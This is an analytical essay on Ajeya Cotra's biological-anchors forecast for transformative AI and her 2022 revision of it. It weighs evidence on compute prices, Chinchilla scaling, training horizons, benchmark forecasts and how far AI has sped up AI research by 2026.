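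METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes both diminishing returns to labour and the direct contribution of computation. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Cotra now works there. The model's inputs are educated guesses. In the model, software improves fivefold a year at the start of 2026, and it must improve by a factor of 4.5 to 67 for AI to go from doing half of AI research tasks to doing 73% of them. At a steady fivefold rate, that step alone would take roughly 1 to 2.5 years. The model still reaches nearly full automation around 2032, so including diminishing returns and computation doesn't by itself push automation far into the future.

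### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In 2022 Cotra could only argue that AI would accelerate its own development. But the first good measurements came from a randomised trial by METR, in which software developers took longer to finish their tasks when they used AI. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she did not expect this to remain true.

By the spring of 2026, people working in AI were reporting large productivity gains from using it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In the second quarter, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

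Researchers disagree about what such numbers mean for the speed of research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test, under which a gain is fourfold only if the company would be just as well off without any of its AI but with its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It considers such a gain very unlikely. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, calculated that eight times as much code implies that researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but colleagues at METR disagreed.

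METR (2026) surveyed technical staff and found lower figures. The median respondent estimated that the value of their work had increased by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly people had misjudged such gains before.

METR then looked at progress itself rather than people's beliefs about their productivity. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt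 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is directly relevant to the computation objection. But outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

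Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Only part of AI progress comes from better software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and computation matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. She estimates that the total gain is equivalent to every researcher working about ten times as fast, with wide uncertainty.

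Her calculation accounts for both the computation objection and the easy gains running out. Four years after the commenter raised the point, she agrees that limits on computation cancel much of the benefit from faster researchers, but not all of it.

People still disagree about what else grew at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points instead to the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computation for their experiments, because they can make better use of it. Accounting for this growth in computation brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

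In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and the computing power used for experiments doubles software progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%.

Tadepalli's correction weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone, on a fixed number of chips. It weakens Cotra's 2022 position much less. She had argued that useful AI would both do some research and attract more investment in it, as happens when a company buys more computers because AI has made its researchers faster. That loop depends on money and chip supply, so it can slow down when either runs short.

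A doubling at one company is still well below the manyfold acceleration that Cotra's lower bar requires. People still set research priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in late November 2026. Forecasters disagree about how soon that will change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, they now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

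The AI researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

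## Why did she give more weight to short training horizons?

Even in 2020, Cotra guessed that models trained on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do. Her examples included customer-service calls, scheduling, copy-editing and repetitive factory jobs. Coding was another, because running and testing code gives a model quick feedback. But she doubted that such a model could transform the economy by itself, because it would be too slow at learning anything new.

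### Why efficient learning seemed to need long examples

Cotra saw two main ways for a model to make the economy grow ten times as fast. It could take over a wide range of jobs, and would have to learn each job's particular skills as a new employee does. Or it could do the hardest parts of science and engineering, in fields moving too fast for human researchers to teach it. Either way, the model would face problems that its training data had not fully covered.

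The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, is a slow way to acquire skills. It adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, using the same rule every time, while a person can reason about what a single example implies. Researchers had used the method for decades without dramatically reducing the amount of data it needs. Cotra therefore expected them to rely on meta-learning, which trains a model to learn well.

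Meta-learning makes the effective horizon long, because small differences in how well a model learns take a lot of experience to detect. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two nearly identical models learns video games faster. Both models may have to play an unfamiliar game for an hour before the difference shows, so the horizon is about an hour. If the models were learning a profession instead, the difference could take months to show.

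In her sketch of the most demanding version, many copies of a model might compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years each. The need to outwit and win over the other copies might favour general intelligence, as it may have done among our ancestors. The model would have to run far faster than a person, taking thousands of steps per second, or the training would take too long.

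Cotra considered shortcuts around this kind of training, which brought her median horizon down to several subjective hours. Efficient learning was still the main reason her median was not much shorter.

### An ability the first systems may not need

Two years later, Cotra had seen little evidence that this kind of meta-learning was cheaper than she had thought. She had predicted that it would not become cheap, and she thought she had been right. She later corrected her hardware prices, which reduces her estimate for the video-game learner from $200 million to about $20 million. This makes it somewhat less likely that cost explains the lack of success.

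Some people thought few-shot learning showed that language models already had the ability. Given a prompt with two English sentences and their French translations, a model will translate a third. Cotra replied that a bilingual person would also understand the pattern almost immediately. The model can already use both languages and only has to infer the task, which takes no longer than reading the prompt. She had not seen anyone use many rounds of conversation to teach a language model a skill it definitely lacked.

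Another supposed counterexample was EfficientZero, a system that learned video games from a couple of hours of play per game, about as long as a person might need to become good at one. But EfficientZero used those hours to learn how each game behaves, such as that the paddle moves from left to right or that touching an enemy is fatal, and then chose its moves by searching through possible futures. Cotra estimated that a person would grasp such facts in 15 to 60 seconds, which would make EfficientZero roughly 100 to 500 times slower than a person at learning them.

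A commenter on her 2022 post called this comparison unfair because the person has already spent years watching things move and collide. That is a good reason not to treat the ratio as a measure of how well the two learning methods work. But a model that replaces workers has to compete with adults who have that experience, so Cotra's comparison is the right one for her purpose.

She also described results that would have changed her mind. One would be a model that trained on several video games and then played an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours. Another would be a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

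Cotra gave more weight to short horizons because she had changed her view of what the first transformative system must do. If speeding up AI research is enough, the system can learn slowly, as long as it learns what it needs before it is deployed. Programming suits such a system because so much training data exists. This data includes public code on the internet, companies' private code and recordings of what engineers type, and slightly smaller coding models can generate more. Code also contains most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its results.

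AI research also splits into short steps. A programmer can change a few lines, run a test and learn within minutes whether the change worked. Once a model has chained such steps to solve a harder problem, developers can train it to reach the same answer directly, as Cotra had suggested in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in essentially this way, by searching through many moves and then imitating the result.

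This argument is weaker for the parts of research with slow feedback. Nobody can tell from a two-minute test whether a new network design will still work in a training run that takes months. People may have to keep deciding which designs to use, which would limit how much the field speeds up.

She still expected AI to eventually learn new skills far more efficiently, but probably only after inefficiently trained coding models had sped up AI research.

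### The GPT-N anchor

Once short horizons seemed more plausible, Cotra noticed that her 2020 model gave little weight to the shortest ones. Its short-horizon anchor ranged from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a midpoint of about 32 seconds on a logarithmic scale, so a language model's horizon of one second was at the very lower end.

In 2022 she gave this case its own anchor, which she called GPT-N after OpenAI's series of language models. It assumes that training a transformative model takes about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. She put significant weight on it but did not say how much.

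Her formula makes training computation proportional to the horizon, so cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to one cuts the computation 32-fold. The short-horizon anchor had a median of 10³¹ FLOP, so the median for GPT-N would be about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still about a million times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. This estimate is rough, since multiplying the central values of her formula gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead, but the 32-fold reduction applies either way.

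Cotra thought that after training GPT-N to predict text, developers would most likely train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for doing it well. The anchor allows this as long as the second stage uses many orders of magnitude less data than the first.

The condition is strict because even a few long tasks can take up much of the computation. An hour-long task takes as much computation as 3,600 one-second examples. If one training example in 3,600 is an hour long and the rest last one second, the hour-long examples account for half of the total computation. If one in 100 is an hour long, the average rises to 37 seconds, slightly above the middle of the old short-horizon anchor.

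Cotra's 2020 report described this disagreement without settling it. On one view, predicting text or other data teaches a model most of what it needs, and a little extra training adapts it to longer tasks. On another, perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must consist of very long examples, which then account for most of the training compute. If 1% of the data consists of year-long examples, the effective horizon is at least three and a half days. Cotra was at first more sympathetic to the second view but became very uncertain. Her forecast explicitly includes the first view through the GPT-N anchor.

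The anchor also requires a lot of data. Cotra's central values imply about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples for a brain-sized model. A commenter on her 2022 post cited an estimate that the public internet has about 3.2 trillion usable tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if every token counts as a full example, that is about 200 times too few. The commenter suggested that audio, video and human feedback could supply more, and developers can also train on less data than is ideal if they use more computation. Still, a developer who could afford to train GPT-N might not have enough good data.

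### How many years does a shorter horizon save?

A 32-fold cut in the horizon reduces the computation by one and a half orders of magnitude, and a 10,000-fold cut reduces it by four. The larger cut is roughly the ratio of Cotra's median horizon of several hours to a language model's one second, since 10,000 seconds is 2.8 hours. How many years this takes off the forecast depends on how quickly effective compute grows.

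| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Years saved by a 32-fold cut | Years saved by a 10,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 trends, once spending reaches its cap | 1.7 times | 6 | 17 |
| Cotra's 2020 trends, 2025–2040 | 2.3 times | 4 | 11 |
| Cotra's expected growth, according to Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 times | 3 | 7 |
| Actual growth, according to Astral Codex Ten | 10.7 times | 1.5 | 4 |

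The 3.6 in the third row is higher than the growth rates in the first two rows, probably because it covers the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise faster.

Under her 2025–2040 trends, the median computation for the old short-horizon anchor becomes affordable in about 2036, and the computation for GPT-N in about 2032. The median computation for the medium-horizon anchor doesn't become affordable until 2046 or 2047. Moving weight from horizons of hours to horizons of seconds can therefore bring the overall forecast forward by years.

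Two people who discussed the report online put all the weight on short horizons in their own versions of the model. One got a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and the other got 2031. Both had also changed some other inputs, though neither remembered the changes as large. The ten-year difference between their answers must come from those inputs, which evidently matter about as much as the horizon does.

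Cotra moved only part of her weight to short horizons. If moving all of it brings the median forward by about ten years, as the first commenter found, this change probably accounts for only a few of the ten years in her revision.

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the choice of anchor had not mattered much. He wrote that the model's median barely changes if it keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the higher and lower anchors cancel out. He also thought the differences between the horizons were small compared with the roughly twelve orders of magnitude that AI had to cross, and with the effect of faster algorithmic progress.

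The first point is correct and doesn't conflict with the commenter's result, which differs because the commenter moved all the weight to one end of Cotra's distribution instead of the middle.

Alexander's second point depends on the growth rate. The medians of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is more than half of the twelve he mentions. Crossing that gap takes about 20 years if growth is 2.3 times a year, but less than seven if it is 10.7 times a year. Horizon length was therefore a major input given what Cotra believed about growth in 2020 and 2022, but it matters much less if growth stays at the pace Alexander reports until transformative AI arrives.

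### Two meanings of "horizon"

Alexander also used METR's measurements to judge Cotra's horizons. He reasoned that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds and was getting through tasks that take hours, so the anchor based on seconds must be wrong. But METR's time horizon and Cotra's effective horizon length measure different things.

| | Effective horizon length (Cotra) | Time horizon (METR) |
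|---|---|---|
| What it describes | How a model learns | What a finished model can do |
| Definition | Experience needed to judge whether a small change to the model helps | Length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time |
| Unit | Subjective seconds of the model's own experience | Time a human expert needs for the task |
| If it is longer | Training costs more | The AI is more capable |

A model can have a long time horizon even if its effective horizon is short. It might learn mainly by predicting the next word and still write a program that would take an engineer a day, because it has learned the steps that make up the program. Cotra suggested in 2020 that skills learned on short problems might carry over to longer ones, as the rules of addition carry over to bigger numbers.

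A rising time horizon therefore does not rule out the anchor based on seconds. If developers achieved the rise mostly with short training examples, the rise would be evidence for the anchor. The anchor also does not imply that a small language model should already be transformative, because it is for a model about the size of a brain.

The two commenters who tested the model also disagreed about what "horizon" describes. One said it is a property of a task, and calculated that GPT-3 could have learned tasks with horizons of up to 2,048 tokens, the most text it could consider at once, because its 300 billion training tokens contain over 100 million stretches of that length. The other said it is a property of a training run, the average amount of experience per example. Cotra's definition fits the second reading. The first commenter accepted this but had a good reason to want a different definition,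 because if the horizon is just an average over training, the model needs another way to represent the fact that a personal assistant is harder to train than a program that summarises text.

METR's measure also has limits. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* against taking that number literally. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so it provides little evidence about much longer projects.

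### Reasoning models and long-running agents

Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning plays a large part in training them, and the reward often depends on the final answer. Each training example is therefore longer than in next-word prediction, so these models are a test of the assumption behind GPT-N that the second stage of training would be tiny.

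The assumption has not held up well. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that OpenAI had probably not built GPT-5 on a substantially better text-prediction model than its predecessors. This suggested that OpenAI saw better returns from reinforcement learning than from further text prediction. The effect on the forecast may be small, though. If reinforcement learning takes as much computation as all the text prediction before it, the total only doubles, which delays the date by less than a year even on Cotra's slower 2025–2040 trend. The anchor would be seriously undermined only if reinforcement learning came to need hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as text prediction.

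Results from long-running agents are relevant to her claim that research splits into short steps. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which AI has to rebuild existing software. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 completing a task that the organisations estimated would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The hardest tasks remained unsolved.

A model that works for 14 hours has not necessarily trained on examples that long. One commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE), suggested that these large tasks may consist of a moderate number of short pieces. A person with a few days could make one reliable improvement, check that nothing else had broken and hand over to the next person. The commenter expected a large human team working this way to make many mistakes in areas the tests didn't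 cover and to write code that was hard to maintain. AI seemed to fail in roughly the same way when it rebuilt software. If so, the weeks of work in MirrorCode support Cotra's view that short steps can achieve a lot, but they are not evidence that AI has learned to manage a long project as a whole.

Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided that the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For success 90% of the time, the predicted limit was more like hours or days. Short steps work when results are easy to check, because an AI can find and fix a mistake before going on. Much AI research involves code and measurable results, but a researcher also has to choose which problem to work on, and no test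 can score that choice in a few minutes.

Another participant in the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* thought that AI might have a large impact even with the horizons it already had. Developers would have to train it on a broader range of tasks and do a lot of tedious work to fit it into each job. It would be weak at learning on the job and strongest on tasks that resemble its training and divide easily into parts. This is close to the coding model that Cotra imagined in 2022.

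*Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* raises a version of her original worry. It argues that training an AI to do all the coding in AI research may require data from long projects, and that such data is scarce. MirrorCode is some evidence against a strict limit of this kind, since an AI did work that would take a person weeks. But rebuilding an existing program is an unusually favourable case, because the original shows exactly what the result should do.

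In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the idea that AI can do without efficient learning. He argues that every job requires judgement and context that people pick up as they work, and that these needs differ from day to day, so no fixed set of skills, however large, would be enough to automate even one job. Patel may be right about whole jobs without refuting Cotra, because her lower bar allows people to keep some of the work, such as supplying the missing context. AI would help less if supplying that context took up most of a researcher's day.

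## How much did AI progress between 2020 and 2022 count?

AI progress between 2020 and 2022, which included systems learning to write short programs and solve competition mathematics problems, played only a small part in changing Cotra's mind. She wrote that she had not closely tracked what particular systems could do. She did count some surprisingly fast progress as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, but she was unsure how much weight it deserved and thought she might be giving it too little.

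Cotra's method gave her few expectations about the near future. It compares the computation used in training with the computation in brains, which doesn't show what a model much smaller than a human brain can do. She illustrated the difficulty by asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for millennia to write code. Nobody knows, so she couldn't tell from a good score on a coding test whether AI was ahead of her forecast or behind it. She would have deferred to people with strong forecasting records about particular near-term achievements, so she had more reason to update when they turned out to be wrong.

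### Four benchmarks

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by the end of June in each of the next four years. The table gives their central forecasts for June 2022 and the results.

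| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high-school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The most striking result was on MATH, where the best score in 2021 was 6.9% and the forecasters did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Progress was slightly faster than they expected on video and slower on altered images.

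The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $20 per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety had no such limit, and thought it about 75% likely that the best MATH score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

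The size of the surprise was partly luck, though. Google's model Minerva, which raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50%, came out on the day the 2022 forecasts closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record would have been below the forecast of 12.7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The jump was real, but comparing the forecast with the record on a single date is a noisy measure of how badly people misjudged the trend.

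Steinhardt reviewed the next year's results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). By June 2023 the best scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had again been far too low on MMLU, but Steinhardt's own forecasts from July 2022 held up well. He had given a 41% chance to a lower score on MATH and a 66% chance to a lower score on MMLU. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. People who had taken the 2022 surprise into account therefore predicted the following year reasonably well, which suggests that one correction to their expectations had been enough.

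Cotra had good reason not to move her forecast far on these results, because fast progress on exam questions seems fairly likely whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2036. She published no likelihood ratio for this evidence, but a ratio of 1.2 would raise her original 15% probability for 2036 only to about 17.5%, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 21%. Her whole revision for 2036 corresponds to a ratio of about three.

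The MATH and MMLU records also came largely from massive computation, and her model already assumed that developers would spend more and more on it. The new information was how much that computation improved performance in mathematics and general knowledge, which her model did not forecast.

### Coding models and continued scaling

Coding models mattered more to Cotra's argument than exam scores did, because she had come to see automated AI research as the route to transformative AI. These models were still limited in 2022. OpenAI's Codex could suggest the next lines of a program or write a short function from a description in English. Her forecast relied on later models doing far more of a researcher's work, and the 2022 models were at most an early sign that this was possible.

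Cotra gave some weight to the fact that deep learning had kept improving as developers used more computation and data. Larger models might instead have stopped getting better, or improved only at tasks that nobody cared about. But in her 2020 model she had already assigned an 80% chance that scaling up that year's techniques would eventually produce a transformative model, so two more years of improvement mostly confirmed what she expected.

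A rough calculation shows how little this evidence could add. Suppose that if scaling were going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that the failure would have become visible between 2020 and 2022. Seeing no failure would then raise the probability that scaling works to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.84

If all of her probability for 2036 depended on scaling, this would raise it from 15% to about 16%. Even if a failure of scaling had been 50% likely to show by 2022, the 80% would rise only to 89%. Two years of progress do little to rule out a failure that sets in only at a much larger scale, because it would not have shown up yet.

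### The price of computation

Cotra's hardware correction is the easiest of her reasons to quantify. In 2020 she assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP, but by 2022 she thought this was nearly ten times too low, even for 2020. Hadshar lists the three corrections behind the change.

| Assumption in 2020 | Correction in 2022 | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train on Nvidia's V100 chip | The newer A100 was two to three times as powerful | 2.5 |
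| Developers pay ordinary rental prices | Big companies pay two to three times less | 2.5 |
| Training uses a third of a chip's maximum speed | Developers had raised this to about half | 1.5 |

Multiplying the factors gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4, or about 3.2 doublings. Cotra expected the computation a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, so the correction equals about eight years of hardware progress. If the first two factors are both 2, the product is 6 and the gain is six and a half years. If both are 3, the product is 13.5 and the gain is more than nine years.

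Her median moves by much less than eight years because better chips are only one of the three trends that make a training run affordable. During those eight years, developers would also have spent more money and found better algorithms. On her 2025–2040 trends, the three together multiply effective compute by 9.4 in less than three years, or in about four once spending reaches its cap. For the middle estimate of the medium-horizon anchor, the correction moves the date from 2046 or 2047 to about 2043.

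A gain of three or four years is still surprisingly large for the reason that Cotra listed last. If each of the other six had been worth at least as much, her median would have moved by more than 20 years, not ten. She ranked her reasons only roughly, and her new median was a personal judgement, not a sum of separate effects. But the comparison is another sign that she gave her reasons only part of the weight they would have in her own model.

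The correction raises the starting point of her hardware trend but not its growth rate, because developers can't keep repeating the gains from discounts and better use of chips. A company that already pays the lowest price cannot negotiate the same discount again, and a chip running at half its maximum speed can at most double its output. Cotra had not looked closely at the growth rate but understood that it had roughly held. *Trends in GPU price-performance* supports this, finding that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, doubled about every two and a half years. The doubling time was about two years for the processors that researchers typically used and about three for the most powerful ones.

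Raising the starting point also raised Cotra's figure for 2025, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Hadshar reported in 2023 that the best chips had already slightly exceeded the new figure, two years early. Cotra's original figure was about ten times too low. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that she had been pretty close on this input.

Even with cheaper computation, Cotra gave only about a 15% chance after the revision that developers could train transformative AI for less than $10 billion. According to Hadshar, she had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Lower spending would offset some of the hardware correction, since halving the budget cancels one of the 3.2 doublings.

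### Did Chinchilla lengthen or shorten the forecast?

Another finding from 2022 could cancel the hardware correction. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for a larger language model or for more training data, and earlier experiments had favoured larger models. To find the best balance, DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so a model twice as large should get twice as much data.

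To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) but was trained on about four times as much text, and it performed better. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later found errors in one of the three methods DeepMind had used to estimate the relationship, but the corrected estimate agreed with the other two, so the main finding stands.

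Cotra's 2020 model used the earlier experiments and assumed that the data an AI model needs grows as N^0.8, where N is its number of parameters. Under the new result, the data grows in proportion to N, so the difference between the two rules increases with model size. The last column of the table shows how much more computation training takes under the new rule.

| Model grows by a factor of | Data grows by, at N⁰·⁸ | Data grows by, at N | Extra computation |
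|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 4 times |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |

The last row is Jacob Hilton's example from the LessWrong discussion *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. He estimated that an increase of this size would move the forecast a few years later, to the extent that the forecast relied on the neural-network anchors.

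A direct calculation for Cotra's brain-sized model gives a similar answer. DeepMind's results imply about 21 tokens of text per parameter for a model with a trillion parameters, while Cotra's central values imply about two training examples per parameter. If one token counts as one example, her model needs about ten times as much data, and therefore computation, as she thought. This would cancel the 9.4-fold gain from cheaper hardware and return the medium-horizon anchor to about 2046.

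One reader put the new figures into a copy of Cotra's model, and the median computation for the neural-network anchors rose about 300-fold, which would take roughly seven years to make up on her 2025–2040 trends. Most of the increase came from correcting the copy's starting estimate of the data required, which had been much lower, and only a small part came from the steeper rule.

Cotra counted Chinchilla as a reason to expect transformative AI later. Several readers thought she had this backwards. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that DeepMind had found a way to reach any given level of performance with less compute, which should bring transformative AI closer. Another reader pointed out that the old training method still worked as well as before, so the discovery of a better one could hardly make developers' task harder.

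One side held a model's size fixed, and the other held its performance fixed. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models illustrate the difference. Training a model of Gopher's size in the best way takes about 17 times the computation DeepMind used for Gopher, so the Chinchilla findings raised the estimated computation for a developer who insists on that size. But a developer who only wants a model as good as Gopher now needs less computation, because Chinchilla is better than Gopher and was trained with the same amount.

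Cotra's model is like the first developer because it sets the size of the network based on the brain's computing power. As the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in the same discussion, transformative AI in her model always requires a "sufficiently expensive model", however good the cheaper ones become. More efficient training can therefore make her model give a later date even while it brings transformative AI closer.

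Holding size fixed makes sense if brains get the right amount of training for their size. A brain-sized model trained the old way would then fall short of human ability, and Cotra would be right to add more data. But doubling the experience a brain receives would require doubling the animal's lifespan or the rate at which its nerve cells take in information, and both are hard to change. Brains may have evolved to be larger to make up for scarce experience. If so, a developer with plenty of data could match a brain with a smaller network.

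The network would not have to be much smaller to cancel the whole increase in computation. Under the new rule, the computation per example and the number of examples both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so total computation grows with the square of that number. Reducing the number of parameters by a factor of 3.2 therefore cuts computation tenfold. A factor of 3.2 is small compared with Cotra's range for the number of parameters, which ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

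One reader objected that a smaller network can't fully substitute for a larger one. With longer training it may reach the same skill, but the larger network learns faster from new data, and fast learning is much of what people mean by intelligence. The reader also thought human learning might follow quite different rules, since people learn from far less text than language models do and receive it in a carefully arranged order. This is a fair objection to the claim that a smaller model could replace all human workers. It has less force against Cotra's 2022 forecast, because she no longer thought the first transformative system had to learn efficiently.

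The argument for an earlier date has limits too. Hilton replied to Kokotajlo that Chinchilla would bring the date forward by years only if it represented several years' more progress than people had expected, and he thought it came nowhere close. Cotra's model already assumed that training methods would keep improving, and Chinchilla was one such improvement. A similar point weakens the argument for a later date. Nostalgebraist noted that Cotra's 2020 report had given substantial probability to data growing in proportion to model size or faster, so her forecast already partly accounted for the finding.

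Chinchilla is therefore weak evidence in either direction. It is a good reason to expect a later date from Cotra's 2020 model, but a much weaker reason to expect transformative AI itself to come later. Chinchilla also set the 67.5% record on MMLU that had surprised the forecasters, which was evidence for an earlier date. Developers soon used the finding to build better models. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, raised the MATH record by 18 percentage points, and Steinhardt guessed that about 4 of those points came from following Chinchilla's rule.

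The Chinchilla finding could delay transformative AI if developers run out of data. At 21 tokens per parameter, a brain-sized model would need about 2,000 times the estimated amount of usable text on the public internet, up from 200 times under Cotra's original figures. One reader expected the shortage to ease because Chinchilla had made learning from less data one of the field's main targets. Nostalgebraist, who otherwise thought the finding should shorten forecasts, still saw the data shortage as a possible reason for delay.

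### Weak sales of language models

Slow commercialization was the other notable evidence for a later date. Cotra was somewhat surprised that by August 2022 companies had not done more to sell language models, and that few products reliably offered more than novelty. When a reader asked what she had expected, she mentioned personal assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding assistants that people found more exciting than Codex.

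Cotra saw two possible explanations. Language models might be less impressive than she had thought, which would be a reason to expect capable AI later. Or companies might find it harder than she had believed to turn a capable model into economic impact, which would delay transformative AI even if the models improved on schedule.

A reader suggested a third explanation, that large technology companies were holding their models back. A chatbot that produced harmful or offensive text could embarrass a company like Google, and nobody knew how to prevent this completely. If companies were holding back, weak sales were a poor guide to what the models could do or what customers would pay for.

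OpenAI's sales took off soon after it released ChatGPT. Its revenue reached about $4 billion in 2024, when AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year, and has kept rising steeply. This largely rules out the first explanation, since customers would be unlikely to pay so much for a novelty. It also fits the third, because a company that was willing to release a general chatbot found a market quickly.

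The second explanation still holds in part. Revenue of $4 billion is less than 0.01% of the world's annual output, and a product can sell well without making the whole economy grow ten times as fast. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach 1% of world output in about five years, but few industries sustain such growth for long. Sales also measure what customers pay, which may be more or less than what AI adds to production.

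Cotra treated the weak sales of 2022 as a minor reason for caution, so the growth in revenue since then should not by itself move her forecast far. The growth matters more to her fourth reason, because it helps pay for faster research on chips and algorithms.

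## Did criticism of the framework change her mind?

Cotra's report drew long public replies in the two years before she revised her forecast. Aldred (2022) listed them in *AI timelines by bio anchors* on 30 July 2022, a few days before Cotra's new post. Some critics thought she had chosen the wrong inputs, and others thought no inputs could make the method work. She accepted several corrections to her inputs but kept the method.

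### Is the brain any guide to the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the most sweeping criticism. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that a brain's computing power is no guide to when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A machine may use computation so differently from a brain that the amount one needs has no useful relation to the amount the other needs. If AGI arrived around 2040, he expected developers to get there by a route nobody yet knew, in which case Cotra would have estimated the computing power needed for a method nobody was going to use.

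In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so the scientist predicts spaceships for the year when shipbuilders can make a ship as big as the moon.

Yudkowsky also found Cotra's median of 2050 suspicious. She made the forecast in 2020, and Charles Platt had remarked that forecasters always put strong AI about 30 years away.

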